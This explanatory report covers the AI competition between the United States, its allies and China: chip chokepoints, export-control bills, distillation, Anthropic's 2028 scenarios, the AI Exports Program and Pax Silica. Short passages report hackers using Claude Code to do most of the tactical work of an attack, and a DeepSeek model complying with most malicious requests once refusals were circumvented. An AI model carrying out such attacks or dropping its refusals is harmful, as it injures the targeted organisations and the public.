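# Frontier AI competition between the United States, the United Kingdom and their allies and rival states: who leads, what losing the lead would cost, and how allies try to keep pace

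## Who builds frontier AI, and what it means to be ahead

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write, program, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Most other countries, including close American allies such as the United Kingdom and Japan, rent these models over the internet or download them.

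A model can lose its place at the frontier within months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The dominance of China and the United States is steadier. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025: 79 from Chinese organisations, 68 from American ones and 17 from the rest of the world. The study uses "frontier" loosely, and the number of releases is a poor guide to quality, but the count shows how few models come from other countries.

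### The AI stack

No country holds all of the AI stack, the layers that an AI service depends on: chips and the tools for making them, data centres and electricity, models, and the applications people use.

Training and running a large AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which specialised chips called AI accelerators do far faster than ordinary processors. American companies lead in designing these chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Google also designs its own.

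Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them by printing circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's silicon wafers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast and stacked close beside the processor. It comes from SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron. TSMC then does most of the packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working part.

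Akimitsu compiled the leading shares as of July 2026, though some of the underlying figures are older. The figure for Taiwanese fabrication comes from a 2021 study.

| Layer | Who leads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI accelerators | Nvidia (United States) | about 86% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% |
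| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 100% between them |
| Cloud computing | three American companies | 63% between them |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% |
| Gallium production | China | 99% |

Finished chips go into data centres, whose largest owners are American technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from such companies. The constraint on data centres is electricity, which, unlike the other constraints, no single firm or state controls. In the United States a new power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, so the speed of approvals helps determine who can build data centres.

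Several of these layers are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms or states supply them that withholding them stops everyone else. Akimitsu compares the layers using a standard index of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and gallium 9,804, while models score only about 1,150, measured by how much customers use each company's models.

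The score for models is low because it counts companies. When Akimitsu groups developers by country instead, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July. So while customers can choose among a dozen firms, a government worried about depending on foreigners can in practice choose between only two countries.

Whoever controls a chokepoint gets power mainly from being able to refuse supply, and much less from being able to raise the price. When an input's price rises, the cost of the finished product rises only in proportion to that input's share of the cost. If gallium makes up a hundredth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1 per cent to the chip's cost, but if gallium stops arriving, the chip cannot be made at any price. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale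 to the United States in 2024. China may not keep this hold permanently, since gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore and other countries could build the plants. EUV lithography would be much harder to reproduce, and in that case China is the buyer that cannot get the machines.

### How models reach their users, and how states restrict them

Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its billions of numerical values, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both need computing power, or compute. Training uses a very large amount at once, while inference needs more with each additional user, so a country short of chips may be able to train a good model but still struggle to serve it to the world.

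Most of the best American models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private and sells access through its own service or a licensed cloud provider. Many of the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the weights and anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own machines. A foreign government can lose access to a closed model if the supplier, or the supplier's government, decides to cut it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded, but the government still needs chips to run it and has no guarantee of a better version next year.

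A model's capabilities can leak through its outputs as well as its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that American companies had documented large distillation campaigns by Chinese laboratories, which spread their requests over many accounts to hide where they came from. Chan added that distillation improves a model only up to a point and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

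Export controls are the main legal means of slowing a rival. They forbid companies to supply a technology to foreign countries or persons without a licence. The first Trump administration stopped the Chinese company Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC, and kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. The Biden administration went further in October 2022 and again in 2023, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Both sets of measures relied on the chokepoints in the stack, and the United States cannot run such a policy alone because Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies control several of them.

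### Who counts as an ally

In this debate, "allied states" usually means democracies with security ties to the United States: the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and most members of the European Union. "Rival states" are countries outside that group that compete with it in AI, above all China. Russia is a military rival of the group but plays a minor part in frontier AI. No single formal AI alliance defines the two groups, and several countries do not fit clearly into either.

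Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, is the nearest thing to a membership list for the US and its allies. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* gives a figure of 35 members, but that is the number of governments that signed a separate, looser statement on AI opportunities.

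Membership in Pax Silica follows the supply chain more closely than alliances or forms of government. Canada is not a member, though it has been a military ally of the United States for generations. Taiwan makes the chips that everything else depends on, yet it was only a "guest contributor" at the launch. Chen, Wu and Gorin pressed American officials to explain that status in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*. Taiwan reached its own joint statement with Washington in January 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU that June. Critics complain that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, which Bean acknowledges while defending it in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

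The Gulf monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are not democracies, but they host American companies' data centres and have money to invest in more, and both have joined Pax Silica. India is a democracy but not a treaty ally of the United States. It signed in February 2026, sooner than Bhandari had thought likely (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). The Indian magazine Open's report on the signing described cooperation among "trusted democratic partners", a description that fits Qatar poorly.

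In November 2026 a smaller group went further when the United States and nine partners, among them the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they undertook to protect sensitive technologies, including the knowledge needed to manufacture them, and infrastructure such as ports, power and communications networks. They also agreed to coordinate against economic coercion. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain.

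Companies can also be hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind, a leading frontier laboratory, has its headquarters in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American. Whether Britain has a frontier developer depends on whether the test is where the researchers work or who controls the company.

### Four kinds of lead

"Who is ahead in AI?" can mean at least four different things, and people often answer one while arguing about another.

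When people say a country is ahead in AI, they usually mean that its best model can do harder tasks than any other country's. Testers compare models on the same sets of problems and often express the result as a capability gap, the number of months one country's best model takes to match a level another country's has already reached. In April 2026, Chan put China's top models several months or more behind.

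A lead in compute means having more of the machines used to build and run AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though its estimate does not capture every owner. Because future models will be trained on these machines, a lead in compute is some indication of who will be ahead next year as well as who is ahead now. Chips can also be owned in one country and located in another. If a company in Seattle owns a chip in Abu Dhabi, both the American and Emirati governments have some say over it.

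A third way to be ahead is to have more customers and revenue. American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese ones do, largely because they charge for access to closed models. Chinese developers have overtaken them in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Downloads alone earn a developer no money, but they can bring influence, since programmers get used to a model and build products on it.

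Finally, adoption is the spread of AI into ordinary use by firms, governments and people, regardless of who built the model. A country can have high adoption without having a frontier developer. The UAE came first in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), with 70.1% of working-age people using AI. The United States, which has the most capable models and most of the compute, came 21st with 31.3%.

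The exact ranks are somewhat uncertain. Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* points out that Microsoft based its estimates mainly on Windows computers and its own products, and only partly captured Apple devices. Microsoft also lacked consolidated data for China, so the ranking does not show whether China is ahead of the United States in AI use. But partial coverage of Apple devices is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 39 percentage points on its own.

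Chan argues more broadly that the American and Chinese governments have different goals. American laboratories talk about artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work, and spend accordingly. Chinese policymakers care more about cheap and efficient models, robots, and the use of AI in factories, hospitals and public services. If Chan is right, test scores show only who is ahead on the American goal.

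Five views of what the United States, the United Kingdom and their allies should do rest on different judgements about which lead matters. The first is that democracies should withhold chips and know-how from their rivals. The second is that the United States should keep its lead by selling its technology to the whole world, so that other countries build on it. The third is that using AI widely matters more than having the best model. The fourth is that states should have sovereign AI, meaning capability they can keep using whatever a foreign government or company decides. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to the Asia Society. Supporters of the fifth view think the race itself is more dangerous than losing it, and favour pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than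 is technically possible. Evidence can at least narrow the disagreements about how large the American lead is, whether export controls preserve it, whether the best models win the customers, what allies would lose if a rival took the lead, how much allies can build for themselves, and whether a country that slows down gets overtaken.

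## First view: democracies should withhold chips and know-how from rivals

Supporters of this view want the United States and its allies to keep advanced chips, the tools for making them and the outputs of the best models from rivals, above all China. The US government has done part of this since the first Trump administration, but supporters want it to go much further, and soon, because they expect AI to become far more powerful before 2030.

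Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for this policy since early 2025. That January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wrote a newspaper article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses contained in a data center", able to design new weapons or cure diseases.

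In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made this argument to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra conceded that China has more science graduates and factories and is ahead in electricity, having added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Washington can do little about these advantages, but it and its allies can refuse to sell chips.

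### Two scenarios for 2028

The fullest statement of the view is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper describing two possible futures. The company published it on 14 May, while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*).

In the first scenario, policymakers tighten the controls and curb distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so when an American laboratory makes a large advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese developers find few customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". Western governments and companies use the better models to fix weaknesses in their software before Chinese hackers can exploit them.

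In the second future, policymakers leave the gaps open or loosen the controls. China still makes few good chips, but its developers buy, smuggle or rent American ones, keep distilling American models, and stay a few months behind. Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in the economy and the armed forces, while Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across poorer countries.

The paper's introduction describes this second future more dramatically, with Chinese companies "even overtaking America". The scenario itself is milder and close to the present, since Anthropic puts today's American lead at "at least several months". The paper argues that a gap of a few months will be much more dangerous once models are much more powerful.

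The two futures diverge only because of American policy. Anthropic leaves out the case in which Washington tightens its controls and China keeps up anyway, and the case in which Washington relaxes them and stays ahead. Critics of export controls expect one or the other, so the scenarios illustrate the argument without testing it. In the good scenario every frontier laboratory is in the United States, so the "democracies" that lead in models are a single country. Its allies supply it with chips and tools and buy its AI.

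### The argument in five steps

| Step | Kind of claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI gives a country lasting power | Part empirical, part forecast | What would allied states lose if a rival took the lead? |
| 2. Compute is the scarcest input to powerful AI | Empirical | Do export controls and limits on copying preserve the lead? |
| 3. Democracies control compute | Empirical | Do export controls and limits on copying preserve the lead? |
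| 4. Denying compute turns a short lead into a long one | Empirical | How far ahead are American models?; Do export controls and limits on copying preserve the lead? |
| 5. A long lead lets democracies set norms and afford caution | Part empirical, part value judgement | Does caution hand the lead to rivals? |

Anthropic's argument about power begins with repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch, censor and arrest everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of that work instead. The company also expects new military capabilities to reach the field "in weeks, not years". Its main example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. It was released to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in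 all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it before anyone else.

Chhabra cited an attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Hackers, whom Anthropic judged to be backed by the Chinese state, used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This is good evidence that AI is valuable to an attacker. But because the hackers used an American model, the attack is a more direct argument for restricting who can use the best models than for being the country that builds them.

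It is harder to establish whether such power would last. Anthropic expects AI to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI widens a country's lead in other fields. This is a forecast, and the rest of the argument would matter much less if rivals could copy each advance within months.

The case for withholding chips starts from the observation that models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more compute. Chinese laboratories have talent, energy and data, but not enough chips. A common reply is that scarcity will teach them to do more with less. Anthropic answers that better algorithms are "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and each improvement yields more when they have more chips to apply it to. As AI systems do more of the research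 themselves, the country with more chips will in effect have more researchers. Anthropic adds that executives at leading Chinese laboratories describe the chip shortage as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. These executives have a reason to complain because they want to buy the chips, but complaining also means admitting a weakness to their investors and customers.

Democracies control compute through chokepoints held by companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which estimates that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. The fourth step depends on the computing power available to Chinese developers, which these figures for Huawei's output don't measure.

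Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones, even though China makes few AI chips. Anthropic attributes the small gap to what Chinese laboratories get from America. Some chips are smuggled in. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also use American chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres full of controlled American chips. Existing controls do not prevent this, because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. The rest of the help comes from distillation, in which Chinese laboratories train their models on the outputs of American ones.

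In July, Chhabra estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead and could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On that estimate, ending distillation alone would have been enough to reach the lower end of Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months.

A sceptic can read the same small gap as a sign that the controls have failed. The two readings lead to opposite policies, and choosing between them requires evidence of how much Chinese laboratories gain from smuggled chips, rented chips and copied outputs.

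Finally, Anthropic argues that when two countries are close in AI, companies rush out models with less testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It says a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and make China more willing to negotiate about safety. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they led. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

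Those results show that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but not that American developers would take more if they were further ahead. A laboratory with a two-year lead could use the time to work on safety or to extend the lead, and in Anthropic's good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Amodei has since written essays in favour of pacing, but other companies would have to make the same choice.

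### The recommendations and the bills

Anthropic recommends that governments close the gaps in the controls by spending more on catching smugglers, restricting Chinese use of foreign data centres and limiting sales and servicing of chipmaking tools. It also recommends that they deter distillation by making it clearly illegal, punishing those who do it, and helping American laboratories share information with each other and with the government. Its third recommendation is to promote exports of American AI, which is the main aim of the second view. Chhabra argued that the United States should sell its whole AI stack abroad but should not fill Chinese companies' data centres with American chips. He also asked Congress to consider barring companies headquartered in China from the best American models.

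Members of both parties have turned much of this into bills. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

The Chip Security Act aims to counter smuggling by making chip companies adopt technical measures to detect whether their products have ended up in forbidden countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

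The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, is the bill that would affect allies most. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Dutch and Japanese companies can still service machines in Chinese factories that American toolmakers may not. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, complained in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". The original bill gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which Washington would extend its own rules to more foreign-made equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

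The AI Overwatch Act covers the chips themselves. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip, though less advanced than its Blackwell line. Mast's version would give two congressional committees 30 days to review an export licence and possibly block it. He wants Congress to review AI chip sales as it has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January, despite White House opposition, and added a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

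None of these bills was law by 9 December 2026, but three were close. The House's final text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, included the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. The Business Times (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026) expected Congress to pass them within days. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, had lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act. This time lawmakers had just questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he knowingly helped chips reach China, and the anger at that hearing did much to advance the bills.

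The text is a compromise. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*) that it bans Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and requires licences for remote access to AI chips. It weakens the MATCH Act but still stops exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy.

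Chhabra had wanted to withhold H200-class chips too, but the version that Senator Jim Banks put into the Senate's defence bill in July allows licences for less advanced chips if the Commerce Department certifies that the sales will not reduce American supply. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks presented it as writing Trump's existing policy into law. An 18-month ban would also expire in the middle of 2028, the year that Anthropic's scenarios describe, unless Congress renewed it. A separate bill against distillation, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed unanimously by May, is not among the three.

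### Who gains from denial

Anthropic gains when Chinese competitors are weaker. Cheap Chinese models compete with Claude for customers, and distillation helps their makers catch up by training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic also needs huge numbers of chips, so it benefits if American buyers get them before Chinese ones, as the GAIN AI Act would have required.

Chhabra answered that Anthropic has given up money for its position. In September 2025 it stopped selling to any company majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever that company operates. This probably did cost it revenue, but a company can lose sales now and still profit later from having weaker rivals.

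Many people without Anthropic's commercial interest reached the same conclusion, some of them earlier. The first Trump administration, in which Pottinger served, began its controls before Anthropic existed. Pottinger now runs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. Supporters in Congress range from Mast and Banks to Democrats such as Senator Andy Kim. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that backs the MATCH Act, says controls on chipmaking tools have helped maintain the American lead in computing power, Manufacturing Dive reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supports the Chip Security Act for a different reason. It argues that American companies could safely export more chips if officials could check where the chips were. Nvidia, the best-known opponent, also has a commercial interest.

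Anthropic's interest matters more when judging some of its evidence than when judging its reasoning. Outsiders can check how many chips Huawei makes or what the law allows in a Malaysian data centre, but not easily Chhabra's statement that Anthropic was closing "millions of accounts per week" for helping distillation, or his estimate of how far ahead American models would be without distillation. Independent supporters who cite the laboratories' figures on distillation add no independent evidence for those figures.

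## Second view: the lead is kept by selling to the whole world

A country can also try to stay ahead by making its technology the one that everybody else builds on. The Trump administration adopted this aim in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House predicts in its online summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards." An ecosystem here means chips, models and software, and the companies and programmers that depend on them.

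David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" at the time, argued in 2025 that market share showed who was winning. By this measure, a country could have the best model and still lose. In his view, the United States would have won if most of the world was running American chips and models in five years, and lost if it was running Huawei chips and DeepSeek models.

### Why market share might be the lead

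Developers of chips and models spend heavily before they sell anything. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), from the bank JPMorganChase, puts American companies' spending on AI in 2025 at $490 billion. On this view, a company that sells to the whole world can spread such costs over more customers and put the revenue into its next generation of products. It also keeps that revenue from rivals, who would use it to develop theirs.

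Customers then become hard to win back. Programmers write much of the world's AI software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its own chips, and moving that software to Huawei's chips can mean rewriting and retesting it. As more programmers learn CUDA, there is more code to borrow, which gives others a reason to learn it too. A health service that has built its records system around one model faces similar work if it switches to another. So a company that wins customers early can keep them even after a rival's product has become as good.

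Supporters also expect that customers will buy from China if America refuses to sell to them. Huawei is a precedent. Allies including Britain installed its cheap mobile-network equipment, and American officials spent years persuading them to remove it. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, thinks something similar has begun with AI models. Washington abruptly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then abruptly lifted them. Lewis says European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic sources", and that China is the only real alternative. His account of how customers reason is plausible, but he gives no sales figures to show how many have left.

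### Who holds this view

The Biden administration put much more weight on denying technology to China, partly because it thought the consequences could be irreversible if China reached artificial general intelligence first. JPMorganChase attributes the change under Trump to China's hold over critical minerals, which made Washington reluctant to retaliate against it, and to AI companies' argument that limits on exports and investment cut the revenue they need to stay at the frontier.

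Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known of these lobbyists. Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, so it gains from almost any spread of AI abroad. It earns the same from a chip whether the owner runs an American or a Chinese model on it, while OpenAI or Anthropic may lose a customer if the model is Chinese. Nvidia's board dismissed Huang in November 2026, amid a scandal over chips that had reached Chinese companies, and reinstated him 11 days later. The board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (Sonnenfeld, Pensalwar and colleagues, 2026).

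Sacks, who had left his post by June 2026, applies similar reasoning to regulation at home. In *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026), he puts the American lead at six to nine months and warns that the US could lose it through overregulation. Anthropic's Chhabra gave the same estimate a month later and asked for tighter controls on China.

### The American AI Exports Program

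On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to turn the plan into an export programme. The department launched it on 21 October, the last day the order allowed, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. It did not invite proposals until April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion". By November the government had renamed it the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence".

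Companies apply in groups called consortia, each of which must offer a "full-stack" package covering every layer a working AI service needs. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out five layers and a rule for each.

| Layer | What it includes | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51% American content by value |
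| Data | Data pipelines and labelling | No supplier from a "country of concern" |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51% American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
| Security | Protection of the models and systems | No supplier from a "country of concern" |
| Applications | Uses such as health care, education or defence | No supplier from a "country of concern" |

Consortium members, subcontractors and local partners cannot come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. A package also cannot include an open-weight model developed in such a country. An American company without a foreign parent must lead each consortium, and the largest supplier in each layer must belong to it.

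The hardware rule is awkward for an industry that makes most of its chips in Taiwan, because American content means value from manufacturing in the United States. But the Commerce Department can accept a package with less than 51 per cent American content and refuse one that reaches that level.

Allied companies can join a consortium but can rarely supply its core. In exceptional cases the department will accept a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" as the main supplier of hardware or models, but only in a package for that company's home country. A French developer could supply a closed model for a package sold to France, but not for one sold to Morocco. An ally can therefore use the programme without giving up its own developer, but the programme does little to help that developer export.

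The International Trade Administration does not guarantee applicants finance or an export licence. Applicants can ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or political risk insurance, but the agency only gives them a priority referral to federal lenders, each of which applies its own standards. This is weaker than the "prioritized access to federal credit" that the law firm Baker Botts told readers to expect in *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The agency also offers introductions to foreign governments and priority in the review of export licences.

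The department had received 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June, three times as many as it had expected, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials complained that they lacked the staff for the work. On 16 November the department named the first 33 packages, which American commercial diplomats will offer to foreign buyers as a menu, according to Stan in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The business-software company Salesforce leads one of them, which combines its cloud architecture with AI agents that run on its own xGen models and those of other companies.

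In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned the government in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Salesforce illustrates their criticism, as it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme would add to American market share if it won over buyers who were about to choose Chinese technology. The department says it prefers proposals for markets where buyers face that choice, but it does not require them.

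Buyers are harder to identify than sellers because applicants did not need to have a buyer. A week after publishing the menu, the Commerce Department agreed to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips to go to Qatar through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres run by American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes the deal as an agreement between governments and does not mention any of the 33 packages.

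### Pax Silica

The Exports Program sells finished AI systems, while the State Department's Pax Silica initiative is meant to secure the minerals, factories and shipping routes those systems depend on. Only ten of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, did not sign.

The ten governments proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. The declaration places no immediate restrictions on trade, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. It also leaves open how the governments will carry it out.

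The United States has announced money for the initiative, but there is little public evidence that it has spent any. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had paid out. The full $250 million would equal about 0.05% of what American companies spent on AI in 2025.

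A second project, the Silicon Highway, would use AI and cryptographic records to check cargo, starting in Panama, so that trusted shipments clear customs faster. The State Department opened the competition on 12 August and closed it eight days later. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing gave the estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner by 17 November.

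The initiative has also met opposition in the Philippines, a country it was supposed to benefit. Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people there protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Pax Silica has attracted members quickly, but by late 2026 it had more agreements than working projects.

### Whether to sell to China itself

Supporters of selling American AI abroad disagree about whether to sell to China. Huang's side would sell China chips, though not necessarily the newest ones. China has a large share of the world's AI programmers, and if they keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to build a rival to CUDA. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". That December, Trump allowed H200 sales to approved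 Chinese buyers only, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.

The other side, including Chhabra and many supporters of the bills in Congress, would sell to everyone except China. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" while saying it wants to win the race. The administration moved some way towards this side in November, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries.

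The argument for making China dependent has two weaknesses. The first is that China does not intend to stay dependent. Its latest five-year plan prioritizes self-reliance in chips and computing power, so Chinese companies may use Nvidia's chips to catch up and then switch to domestic ones. The American Enterprise Institute, where Scissors works, published an article in November titled *You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab*.

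The other weakness is that China cannot make enough advanced AI chips even for its own companies, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia chip sold in China takes no sale away from Huawei and gives China more compute. Nvidia's sales could still keep programmers accustomed to CUDA, but they would not reduce Huawei's revenue until Huawei could meet Chinese demand.

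The same shortage makes it less likely that a country cut off from American chips could quickly replace them with Chinese ones. It could easily download a Chinese open-weight model, though, so the warning about driving customers to China is more convincing for models than for chips.

### When American chips run Chinese models

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick also make the main objection to selling chips everywhere, which applies even if none go to China. American companies fill data centres around the world with American chips and rent out the capacity. Some of their customers are inference providers, which run models for other people, and many of these providers offer Chinese models. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also publishes resources to help companies run Chinese open models on its hardware. American chips therefore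 help Chinese developers gain users, influence and some revenue that China's own chip industry could not yet provide.

Selling full-stack packages is a partial answer, because the buyer gets an American model along with the chips. But a buyer that controls its own hardware can usually add a Chinese open-weight model later. On 30 November the government opened a second phase of the Exports Program, in which companies can apply for help with single deals that do not cover the full stack. This may increase chip sales, but it gives up some of the bundling that would have helped American models.

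Supporters of wide sales reply that refusing to sell would be worse, because it speeds up Chinese chipmaking. Companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue and experienced users. JPMorganChase notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips, and Lewis says that misapplied export controls generally "spur foreign competition". But China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before the American controls of October 2022, so they can be responsible for only part of that effort.

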